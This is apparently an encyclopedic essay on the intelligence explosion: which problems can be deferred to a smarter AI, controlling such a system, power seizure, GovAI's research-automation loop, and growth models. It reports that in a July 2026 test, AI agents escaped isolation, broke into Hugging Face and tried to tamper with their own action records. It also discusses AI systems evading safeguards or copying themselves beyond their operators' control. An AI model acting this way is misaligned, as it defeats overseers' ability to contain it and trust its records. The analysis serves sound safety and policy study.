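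The numbers are only illustrative, but the advice depends on how likely the machine is to arrive. If it never arrives, the theorem comes twenty-five years early and is worth 25 units, while the safety work is worth nothing. At a 10 per cent chance of arrival, the theorem is worth 23.5 units and the safety work 10. The safety work is worth more once the chance exceeds about 22 per cent. A mathematician can accept all of Bostrom's reasoning and still carry on with the theorem if she thinks superintelligence is very unlikely, or if she has no talent for safety research and would not improve the odds.

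In a footnote, Bostrom suggested only that some of the best minds might move to problems where an earlier solution makes a difference. He denied there that everyone should give up pure mathematics or philosophy.

Haggstrom found an odd consequence of valuing discoveries this way. Two groups of mathematicians announced proofs of the same result, Parisi's conjecture, on the same day. Suppose that if neither group had worked on it, the proof would have taken another ten years. Each paper is then worthless by Bostrom's measure, because the other would have appeared anyway, yet together they brought the result forward by a decade. Similarly, if every researcher drops a problem, assuming that somebody else or a machine will solve it, the problem may stay unsolved for longer than any of them expected.

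A commenter on Haggstrom's post objected, more practically, that nobody can tell in advance when a result will matter. Google's early search engine relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which is about a century old. The theorem could have come fifty years later without harming Google, but not two hundred, and nobody could have known this when Perron and Frobenius were working. Haggstrom agreed that such judgements are extremely hard, but replied that researchers have to choose their problems under uncertainty anyway, and that if they gave up on comparing problems they couldn't choose at all. His reply seems right, but because these judgements are so hard, a confident list of deferrable problems will contain mistakes.

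### A machine docile enough to explain its own control

Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good's claim often leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. In 1959, Good had treated control as a task for people, writing that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1965, he expected the machine to provide the instructions for controlling it.

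Relying on a smarter system to solve the problem of controlling it is close to circular. People want the machine's advice on control because they are not sure they can control it, but the same uncertainty is a reason to distrust the advice. A machine with aims of its own might recommend a safeguard it can get around. Greater intelligence doesn't make this less likely. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a system that is excellent at solving problems might not aim to solve ours.

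The best reply is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A mathematician can verify a proof she could not have discovered, and engineers can test a proposed safeguard before they rely on it. Developers could also use a weaker system that they can still supervise to help them control a stronger one. People could then delegate much of the work on control, though not to the system they are worried about, and they would still need independent grounds for trusting the weaker system. Some advice is also very hard to check. If a system recommends a training method to keep its successor honest, there may be no proof to read and no quick test that would expose a mistake.

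Good himself became less hopeful. In 1962 he had already written that ultraintelligent machines would need to give political and economic advice just to make up for the problems they caused, such as overpopulation once disease had gone and unemployment once the machines had designed cheap robots. According to Barrat, he opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Even a well-understood method of control does not help much if competing countries won't stop to use it.

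### Problems that arrive before the system does

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people can sensibly defer some problems. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, a laboratory that searches by hand today gets its results only a few years sooner. They also see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. But deferral fails if the problem arrives, or the chance to solve it passes, before a system exists that can handle it.

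MacAskill and Moorhouse's most serious example is a seizure of power. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance, because the people who had seized power would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since AI systems can take over more easily when they are helping willing humans who already have some power. They make a similar point about public debate, which AI might disrupt before anyone has AI that can competently manage the disruption.

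Delay can also close off an opportunity. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, politicians and chief executives hold their posts for years, and people need time to learn enough to judge what an AI system tells them. Procedure can slow a response even in an emergency. In the United States, an advisory committee met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. A cleverer vaccine designer would not have shortened that wait, which may have been partly due to a rule that the regulator must announce such meetings at least fifteen days in advance.

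Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising to share power and benefits, whichever of them builds superintelligence first. To see why both might sign, suppose that each country values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so that the first tenth matters more than the last. Suppose also that one country has an 80 per cent chance of winning everything and the other has a 20 per cent chance. The gamble is worth 0.80 to the favourite and 0.20 to the outsider. A guaranteed split of 80 to 20 is worth about 0.89 and 0.45, so both are better off with the split. But once the favourite has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing is worth only 0.89, so it no longer has any reason to share.

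The deal therefore has to bind a winner who would like to escape it and may be able to. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such commitments are very hard to make credible, and suggest that AI could help. But that help may not arrive until after both sides would need to sign.

Someone who favors leaving later problems to a smarter system can argue that people are poor at preparing for problems they have never seen. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that decision-makers in 1925 could not have foreseen most of what the next century would bring. A superintelligence might also negotiate treaties far faster than diplomats do, and whoever controls it might ignore existing treaties. These replies have some force against another of their examples, a new agreement on outer space that they expected by around 2027. They note that the last significant space agreement has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged,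 but for most of that time nobody could have made money from an asteroid, so its survival is weak evidence that a treaty would hold once the resources became valuable. The replies are much weaker against the example of a seizure of power, because the only system able to undo the damage would belong to the people who caused it.

Preparation can also mean getting a smarter system's help sooner and making sure that people can use it, and the prospect of such a system is the reason to start this work now. Researchers can collect the data that a specialised AI system will need, and governments can change procurement rules that keep officials from using the best models. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that getting help even a few months sooner could be enormously useful in a period of very fast change, because the help might then arrive before the problem. Early work can also influence who has access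 to AI advice, and whether AI advisers flatter their users or question them.

### Problems that need experiments, materials or time

Most problems can't be solved by thinking alone. Finding out whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years requires treating patients and waiting five years, or finding an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology much more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

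Even in these fields, a system that was better at science than people would choose more informative experiments, run more of them at once and waste fewer on bad ideas. If nine drugs would fail in successive trials before a tenth worked, a system that picked the tenth drug first would save most of the time, although it could not shorten the successful trial. Slow experiments limit how fast the system can work, but they don't give human researchers an advantage over it, so they are not a reason to reserve these fields for people.

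Even people who expect a smarter system have a reason to begin some work early, because no later system can go back and collect data that nobody recorded. Researchers who start recording the health of a large group of people today will have thirty years of data in thirty years' time. Seeds and samples from melting glaciers also have to be collected before they are lost. Some work within a field can therefore wait, while other work in the same field can't. In medicine, the search for drug candidates can be left to a better system, but a long study of ageing is worth starting now even if its designers expect a machine to analyse the results.

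### Questions of value and legitimacy

Some of the hardest later problems concern what people ought to want. Bostrom (2006) wrote in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", meaning a matter of working out the right answer. In *Superintelligence* he added a principle of epistemic deference, which holds that people should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever they can because its beliefs are more likely to be true than theirs.

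Indirect normativity applies this idea to the system's own goals. *Indirect normativity*, a wiki entry created by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI tries to do what people would have wished if they had developed further in favourable circumstances. In a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, the blog Productivity Readers quotes Bostrom as liking it mainly because it leaves room for moral growth. A machine that followed today's moral beliefs to the letter would preserve today's mistakes. The blog also describes a simpler alternative that Bostrom calls moral rightness, in which the AI's goal is to do whatever is morally right, and it uses its superior abilities to find out what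 that is.

Both proposals leave the hard thinking to the machine, but before people switch it on, they still have to decide whose wishes count, what makes circumstances favourable, and what the machine should do if people's improved wishes still conflict. The goal of moral rightness assumes that there are moral facts to find, so people must also tell the machine beforehand what to do if there are none. Indirect normativity leaves people fewer decisions to make at the start, but a mistake in any of them could affect everything that follows.

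People also have to settle more ordinary questions in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI system instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President. Whoever writes those instructions decides how sure the system must be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before it refuses, even if they don't mean to.

Leaving later problems to a smarter system also raises a problem of legitimacy. A perfect forecast of an election could not replace the vote, because voters are entitled to choose as well as to get the result they would have chosen. Many people feel similarly about moral deference, which means accepting a moral conclusion on someone else's word. A person who gives up meat only because a reliable adviser told her to may be doing the right thing, but she doesn't yet understand why it is right. If part of the aim is for people to understand and choose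 for themselves, a smarter system cannot do that part for them.

Haggstrom considered a version of this worry for mathematics, that its value may lie in humans doing the work. He thought this arbitrary and a poor argument to put to taxpayers, although he admitted that he gets no thrill from chess games between computers. Another commenter replied that mathematicians aim to understand mathematical structures, and that theorems are a by-product. Both have a point, because a patient who needs a cure doesn't care who found it, but a student who wants to understand a proof gains little from hearing that a machine understands it.

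The strongest answer to the objection about legitimacy is that a superintelligence could do most of the analysis while people make the decisions. An elected parliament could ask it for the consequences of ten policies, listen to its moral arguments, and then vote. People can also authorise someone to act for them, as they do with judges and central bankers, and keep the right to withdraw that authority. But they might not take good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials can already listen to impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for their loyalty or ideology.

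On some questions, the system's advice would be suspect. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of problems includes whether AI systems can have feelings and deserve rights. Companies that own such systems would benefit from training them to deny that they are sentient, or to say that they enjoy serving. If they did, the systems' answers about what they deserve would partly reflect the companies' interests. A much more intelligent system trained the same way would not necessarily answer more honestly.

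### Conflicts that more intelligence does not remove

The argument assumes that the system works for "us", but people want different things. In some disputes a cleverer mediator would help a lot. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several reasons why people miss deals that would benefit both sides: nobody notices the deal, it costs too much to negotiate, one party would have to reveal a secret, or neither trusts the other to keep its word. AI could help with all of these. Two governments could each give their secrets to an AI delegate, and the delegates could agree on terms, report only those terms and keep no other information.

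Other disputes are about who gets what. If two countries each want sole control of the same territory, no mediator can give it to both, however well it understands the problem. Each country is also likely to have its own superintelligent adviser, which would look for ways to help it win. The tools for making binding promises would also let countries make binding threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that blackmail would especially favour reckless groups, because a group that values many lives, including its own members', cannot credibly threaten to destroy them.

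They hope that abundance will soften such conflicts. If cooperation makes everyone many times richer, leaders should care less about getting a slightly larger share of the wealth and more about not destroying it. This is plausible for food, energy and medicine, where people mostly want enough, but less so for military superiority or a holy site, where much of the value to one side comes from the other side not having it. People who want those things will still have to accept, themselves, some rule for dividing them or living without them.

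### Better at every task, but short of compute

Step 5 of the argument is that if the system is better at a task, people are not needed for it. Economists have long distinguished being better at a task from being the only one needed for it. According to the principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo, someone who is worse at everything can still do useful work, because the better producer's time is limited and has other uses.

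Suppose an hour of a data centre's computing can produce either 100 reports or 20 lessons, and a person can produce one of either in an hour. The data centre is better at both, but in the time it takes to produce a lesson, it could have written five reports. A person who teaches one lesson therefore frees enough computing for five more reports. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, introduce this reasoning with a common comparison, in which people are to an advanced AI what ants are to people. Some argue that the AI would keep us around because it too has limited time and could gain from trade. But people hardly ever trade with ants, so the comparison is not very reassuring. Trade requires the weaker side to understand what the other wants and to be worth the trouble of dealing with.

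Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies the principle to an economy in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with compute. He separates bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while everything else grows. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. The economy uses compute for every bottleneck, because the number of people is roughly fixed and any bottleneck left to them alone would soon limit growth. People work alongside the machines or do supplementary jobs.

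In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Output = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Output now depends on the sum of what people and chips contribute, whereas before production needed both. Each worker's wage settles at the value of the compute needed to do that worker's job, which is above zero. In Restrepo's summary, AGI makes labour replicable but not redundant. Labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H), which falls towards zero as compute grows.

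By his figures, this could take some time. He cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers, and uses 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. If replacing a person took as much computing power as a brain uses, replacing eight billion people would take between 8,000 and 8 million times what the world has now. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing power doubles every seven months. At that rate, machines would need about eight to thirteen years to catch up. More efficient algorithms would shorten this, and a shortage of chips or electricity would lengthen it. Until then, human researchers would still make a noticeable difference, even with AGI.

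Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Restrepo, most human work will escape automation because it isn't important enough. In the paper itself, Restrepo writes more cautiously that much of today's work "may never be automated". He also leaves out the cost of supervising people or correcting their mistakes, which could make human help worth less than the compute it saves. Restrepo discloses that he sits on an advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) praise him for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes a rigorous debate possible.

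Restrepo also applies the model to science. AI takes over all the essential scientific work, so progress no longer depends on the number of human scientists, but growth settles at a steady rate set by the growth of compute. Restrepo concludes that "we would not be missed", which is nearly what Good claimed. Because this conclusion comes from a model without runaway growth, it supports separating the last invention from the explosion.

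Scarce compute also makes it less likely that the system will be available when needed. AI may be able to solve a problem long before anyone finds it worthwhile to run AI on it. Families affected by a very rare disease might wait years while data centre owners pursue more profitable work, so a human researcher's work on the disease in the meantime would still be worthwhile.

### Which problems can wait

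Most problems need some work now, but the rest of the work can wait. For some of these problems, the table shows which part people could reasonably leave to a better system and which part they could not.

| Problem | What can wait | What cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem with no urgent use | Nearly all of it | Teaching people who want to understand the subject |
| Finding a new drug | Much of the search for candidates | Long studies, and care for patients who are ill now |
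| Controlling the first superintelligence | Research that a weaker, trusted system can do | Finding good grounds to trust that system |
| Preventing a seizure of power | Fine detail of later institutions | Rules and safeguards that apply before anyone can break them |
| Rights for AI systems | Much of the philosophy and science | Provisional rules, and advice that owners have not shaped |
| Dividing resources in space | Technical plans | Any agreement that depends on not knowing who will win |

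Everything in the middle column depends on the system arriving roughly when people expect it, doing what they ask, and having enough compute to spare for the problem. If it comes twenty years late, the theorem will go unproved for another twenty years, and few people will have suffered. A hospital that stopped its cancer research to wait for the system would have let patients die. The case for deferring a problem is strongest where delay does little harm, and a researcher who is unsure when the system will arrive has good reason to keep working on problems where delay does a lot of harm.

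## Why proponents call it the central event of the future

A system that could take over even part of the world's research would be an important invention, but many people who expect an intelligence explosion go further and think the rest of the future depends on it. GovAI wrote in a September 2026 paper that it could be "the most consequential technological development in history". Proponents give four reasons for this view. Each assumes something different, and a reader can accept one without the others.

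### Most other goals would depend on it

Almost anything people want to achieve, from curing malaria to keeping a small country independent, takes planning and invention. A system far better than people at both could greatly advance a goal or defeat it, depending on what the system does and for whom. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that an AI able to develop its own successor could start a process that "would utterly transform the economy and the broader world".

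The argument depends on the system having broad abilities and on people using them. It also depends on a shortage of good thinking being the main obstacle to achieving goals, which is truer of developing a malaria vaccine than of settling a border dispute.

A proponent who calls the intelligence explosion the central event of the future has to argue more than that it would affect nearly every human goal. They also have to argue something about its speed, its permanence or the power it would give to whoever achieved it first. Electricity also came to affect nearly every human goal, but it did so over decades, and its outcome was not decided in any particular year.

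### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the technical and political history of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In this version, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If people didn't speed up too, it would be as if everyone in the real century had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

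They think AI will probably bring about a decade like this. To estimate this, they compare the extra research effort it would take with the effort AI could supply.

The estimate of the effort required comes from a standard growth model, in which ideas become harder to find and researchers active at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. In the model, research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, which improves technology by 1.25 per cent a year. Because of the duplication, making progress ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times as much research effort. Effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, which multiplies it by about 29 over ten years.

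21.5 × 29 ≈ 620

Human research effort, growing at 4 per cent a year, would rise by only about half in that time.

AI research effort depends on how many AI systems can run and how capable they are. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, the compute available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the compute needed to run a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI workers each year as the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not assume that this growth will last, and they give two cases for the ten years after "parity", the point at which AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do.

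| Input | Conservative case, over ten years | Aggressive case, over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | No growth | 1,000 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10,000 times | 10 million times |
| Inference compute | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| Resulting AI research effort | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |
| Human researchers | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

In the conservative case, AI's work on its own software brings no acceleration at all. AI research effort still rises ten-million-fold, which by their calculation would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress. (A later passage in the paper puts the lower figure at ten billion, but the inputs multiply to ten million.)

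The conclusion does not depend on any single growth rate in the table. Better efficiency alone would supply 10,000 times the effort and more chips alone would supply 1,000 times, both more than 620. The starting number also matters little. At 25-fold growth a year, 100,000 AI researchers would become ten million, roughly the number of human researchers today, in about seventeen months. At the conservative rate of fivefold growth, this would take just under three years.

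The result depends mainly on the assumption of parity, because AI has to be able to replace people in nearly all the thinking that research requires. Suppose that people must still do 30 of every 100 hours of work on a project. However many AI systems do the other 70, research can go only about 3.3 times as fast, so a decade yields at most about 33 years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect parity within two decades and think it could come much sooner. They base this judgement largely on benchmark results, and fast growth in the number of AI systems doesn't establish that parity will arrive by then.

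Research also needs laboratories and equipment, so they raise the required effort to 10,000 times, which is still far below ten million. But in the formula behind this allowance, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. In a footnote they try a harsher assumption, credited to Phil Trammell, that extra researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. Technology then improves by 19.6 per cent a year, compared with the 15 per cent needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. They admit that the case "no longer seems clear", and this version doesn't yet account for ideas becoming harder to find.

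The estimate is also an average over all fields, so the fields that AI speeds up most could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. Patients would then notice much less progress than the phrase suggests.

Proponents expect industry to expand after an intelligence explosion. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year, but works five times the hours. It does $250,000 worth of work a year, costs perhaps $25,000 a year to run, and pays for itself in under six months, so an owner who reinvested everything could double the number of robots about twice a year. This calculation uses today's wages, which would probably fall as robots multiplied, so it is more accurate for the first robots than for later ones.

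### Millions of researchers inside one company

GovAI's paper focuses on a narrower process, the software loop, in which better AI systems enlarge a company's effective research workforce and that workforce produces better systems. Chip design has long had a similar loop, since better chips run better design tools, but people still do much of the work. In AI research, each advance would speed up a growing share of the process.

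GovAI estimates that once AI reaches expert level, a single developer could run the equivalent of "at least millions" of top human researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which GovAI treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10¹³ by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million with the tenfold error GovAI allows in either direction.

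The figure depends on expert-level systems costing about as much to run as today's, and on the company using all its inference compute for research instead of serving customers. It also covers only labour, and the twenty million AI researchers would have to share whatever chips the company had for experiments.

GovAI argues that the effect could still be large because AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence about the effect of adding researchers. A restaurant with ten cooks would serve far fewer meals if it lost nine of them, but it would not serve ten times as many if it hired ninety more and kept the same stove.

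GovAI lists four frictions that could slow the loop: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time, such as training runs. Using estimates from three areas of AI research, it calculates that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. The estimates are uncertain, and in two of the three areas the plausible range includes values at which progress would fade.

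The paper describes three risks: AI could advance faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of it, and checks on power could erode. GovAI illustrates the first with viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. The outlook is better for computer security, because attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI.

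### Early choices that nobody could undo

If a new technology goes badly, people can usually change how they use it. Proponents fear that people could not do this with the first systems to come out of an intelligence explosion. A system with the wrong aims might pass them on to successors it helps design, or copy itself to computers its owners don't control.

AI systems have already gotten out of bounds on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to GovAI, the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. GovAI warns that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers and be difficult to contain.

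A dictator's power could also become permanent. Dictators need soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI did their work, a dictator would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

All this assumes that whoever holds the advantage early can keep it. Rulers die and empires lose wars, which is some reason to doubt that. But people have usually been able to remove bad rulers because they were about as capable as the rulers, and GovAI argues that checks on power work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post from November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass "the full point of no return" during 2027. Most early choices are less final. A government that taxes AI badly or licenses the wrong company can reverse the decision a few years later if it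 is still in charge.

### How a small lead could become decisive

Suppose one company is four months ahead of its nearest rival. At today's pace of AI progress, customers may hardly notice the difference. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the rival is still four months behind, the leader's systems will be ahead by what would take forty months at today's pace. GovAI expects the same to apply between states, where a modest lead in military research could become decisive.

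This assumes that the rival cannot catch up by copying or stealing the leader's work, and that better AI quickly brings power over the physical world, even though weapons and factories take time to build. It also assumes that the leader acts in time. If progress levels off, the rival will have the same systems four months later, so the lead matters in the long run only if the leader has already used it to do something lasting, such as disabling the rival's computers.

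The belief that an intelligence explosion is coming is enough to create a danger of conflict. GovAI points out that a government might threaten or attack a rival because it expects the rival to gain a decisive lead.

### Whether adoption sets the pace

GovAI admits that the consequences are uncertain. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because scientists would still have to run experiments and companies would still have to find suppliers and satisfy regulators. Progress could also spread to competitors quickly enough to preserve checks on power, and AI could help with safety research.

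Delays of this kind are central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what to do with them, and then organisations and laws adapt. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor say each stage has its own speed limits. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities advance rapidly, because improving an AI's design does not remove obstacles outside it. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. They would therefore focus more on how people deploy AI than on how fast developers improve it.

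Narayanan told O'Reilly that recursive self-improvement would be no exception. He cited figures from OpenAI's chief executive as evidence that adoption lags. Nearly a year after the company released its first reasoning model, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 per cent of paying users were using these more powerful models on a given day. Their use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 and made the software choose the model automatically, which shows how a lag can end.

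Evidence from 2026 gives this view some support. The economist Noah Smith wrote in July, in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, that AI had just disproved an 87-year-old mathematical conjecture, yet people still drove to work and sat in front of computers much as before. Productivity growth was decent but unremarkable, and there were slightly more long-distance truck drivers than ten years earlier. This is good evidence against the idea that very capable AI transforms an economy at once, but it is little help in predicting what happens over ten years.

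The argument about adoption is weakest inside AI companies. A company that uses its own model for research can put each new version to work almost immediately, without waiting for customers, so the loop could speed up while hospitals were still negotiating contracts. Some harm can also happen before adoption, as when the agents taking an internal test broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed rather than when it is developed, could reply that letting agents run at all is a kind of deployment, and that the remedy is better containment. This is reasonable, but it means that deployment also needs controlling inside the developer's own laboratory.

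In the guide, written after GPT-5's release in August 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also said that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. That claim looks less secure now. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that the evaluation organisation METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument still holds, because it concerns what happens after AI improves.

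### Whether the explosion is the right thing to argue about

Smith returned to the subject in a November 2026 essay on Noahpinion. He accepts that an explosion would be very important but doubts that people should organise the debate around it. He argues that if there is a level of ability at which an explosion starts, developers will reach it sooner or later. Halving the speed of progress might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he does not believe anyone could arrange one. He also does not expect alignment research to keep up once an explosion has begun.

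Smith seems too quick to dismiss the extra two to five years as "small potatoes". If some early choices are irreversible, a few more years to negotiate a treaty or test a method of control could matter a great deal. It may also be possible to slow the explosion itself. GovAI suggests that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period, though such a rule would be hard to enforce against a company or country that wanted to evade it.

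In his other, stronger argument, Smith sees no obvious reason why an intelligence explosion would be more dangerous than the progress already happening. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, and nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. If steady progress continues, AI will be superhuman in most fields within fairly few years anyway.

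An explosion would at least leave people less time to respond. Suppose AI reaches the same level over fifteen years in one case and over one year in another. In both cases, most human goals depend on what the AI does, and an AI with the wrong aims could take control. But in the slower case, people have fifteen years to notice and correct failures, and a rival four months behind remains a serious competitor. Slow progress therefore weakens the arguments from speed and from a decisive lead. The argument about irreversible choices keeps much of its force. A government could still use AI to make its rule permanent over fifteen years, and might meet less resistance because each step would be small.

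### If it happened, and whether it will

All four reasons concern what would follow if an explosion happened, so none of them makes it more likely. Someone can agree that an explosion would be important and still doubt that it will happen. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on Smith's site, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, yet he expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology. In the 2024 survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median AI researcher did not expect an explosion but thought it had a substantial chance. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published on Hyperdimensional in February 2026, Dean Ball calls automating AI research one of the most important things in the history of the field, but thinks it might only bring faster progress of the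 familiar kind.

Some people who say the explosion is imminent would profit if investors believed them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) calls the explosion one of the promises of the AI boom and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. This financial interest is a reason to check the companies' evidence carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Many of GovAI's authors, moreover, work at universities.

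High stakes can justify preparing for something unlikely, as when people insure a house against fire. How much preparation is justified also depends on its downsides. GovAI asks policymakers to consider making companies report how far they have automated their research. This would have few downsides and might be worth doing even if the chance of an explosion were only a few per cent. Stopping AI development would delay new medicines and other benefits whether or not an explosion was coming, so a government would need a much higher probability, or much graver stakes, to justify it. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, worries in Hyperdimensional that fear of a runaway loop is leading to policies that would ban AI progress in fields such as biomedicine. He still supports laws that keep people in practical control of how AI companies develop their systems.

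## Growth models: when compounding speeds up and when it fades

Whether AI's work on AI produces an explosion depends on how quickly each improvement leads to the next. Researchers have built growth models to study this. One of the earliest is Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, and Chalmers traced the "speed explosion" to it. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes the model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), a paper on the mathematics of these feedback loops.

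In this model, AI systems do all the research behind faster computers, so each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the times add up as follows:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half of the remaining time. After t years the machines are 4 ÷ (4 − t) times as fast as at the start, so their speed follows a hyperbola. They are twice as fast after two years, eight times as fast after three and a half, and forty times as fast about five weeks before the end of the fourth year.

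The roboticist Hans Moravec later noticed that speeds don't have to double each time. Suppose every generation of machines takes the same amount of design work, and the first takes two years. If the nth generation works n² times as fast as the first, the design times are 2, 2/4, 2/9 and so on, and they add up to about 3.3 years. If it works only n times as fast, the times are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. The tenth generation arrives after about six years and the thousandth after about fifteen, but the machines never reach infinite speed.

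Both versions assume that each step takes no more work than the last. Ord points out that in chip-making, each step has taken more work and more money than the one before.

### One equation for several kinds of growth

Economists usually describe a feedback loop with an equation for the rate of change. Let A be some measure of AI capability, dA/dt the amount by which it rises per unit of time, and k a fixed number. Then

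dA/dt = k × A^r

where ^ means "to the power of". The exponent r describes how strongly present capability helps to produce more. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the amount added each month, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long | Linear |
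| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | Quadratic |
| 1 | The same | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | Hyperbolic |
| 2 | Half as long | Hyperbolic, as in Solomonoff's model |

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in a finite time. According to Ord, people who use these models usually think a hyperbola could fit a large part of the rise before some limit took over.

Human history may offer a precedent. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years, the growth rate of the world's population had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an r of 2. Percentage growth has been falling since the 1960s, so the pattern no longer holds. A hyperbola fit the population fairly well for a very long time, but extending it into the present century would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

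### Jones's model with AI researchers

The equation above does not explain where r comes from. For that, most recent work starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ (delta) their basic productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of technology cuts its percentage growth rate by about a quarter, unless more researchers join.

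With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this model keeps slowing. Jones attributed the steady progress of the past to population growth, which supplied more and more researchers.

AI could supply them instead. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the compute that runs AI researchers. If AI can do research as well as people, and A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So L = C × A, and Jones's equation becomes

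dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

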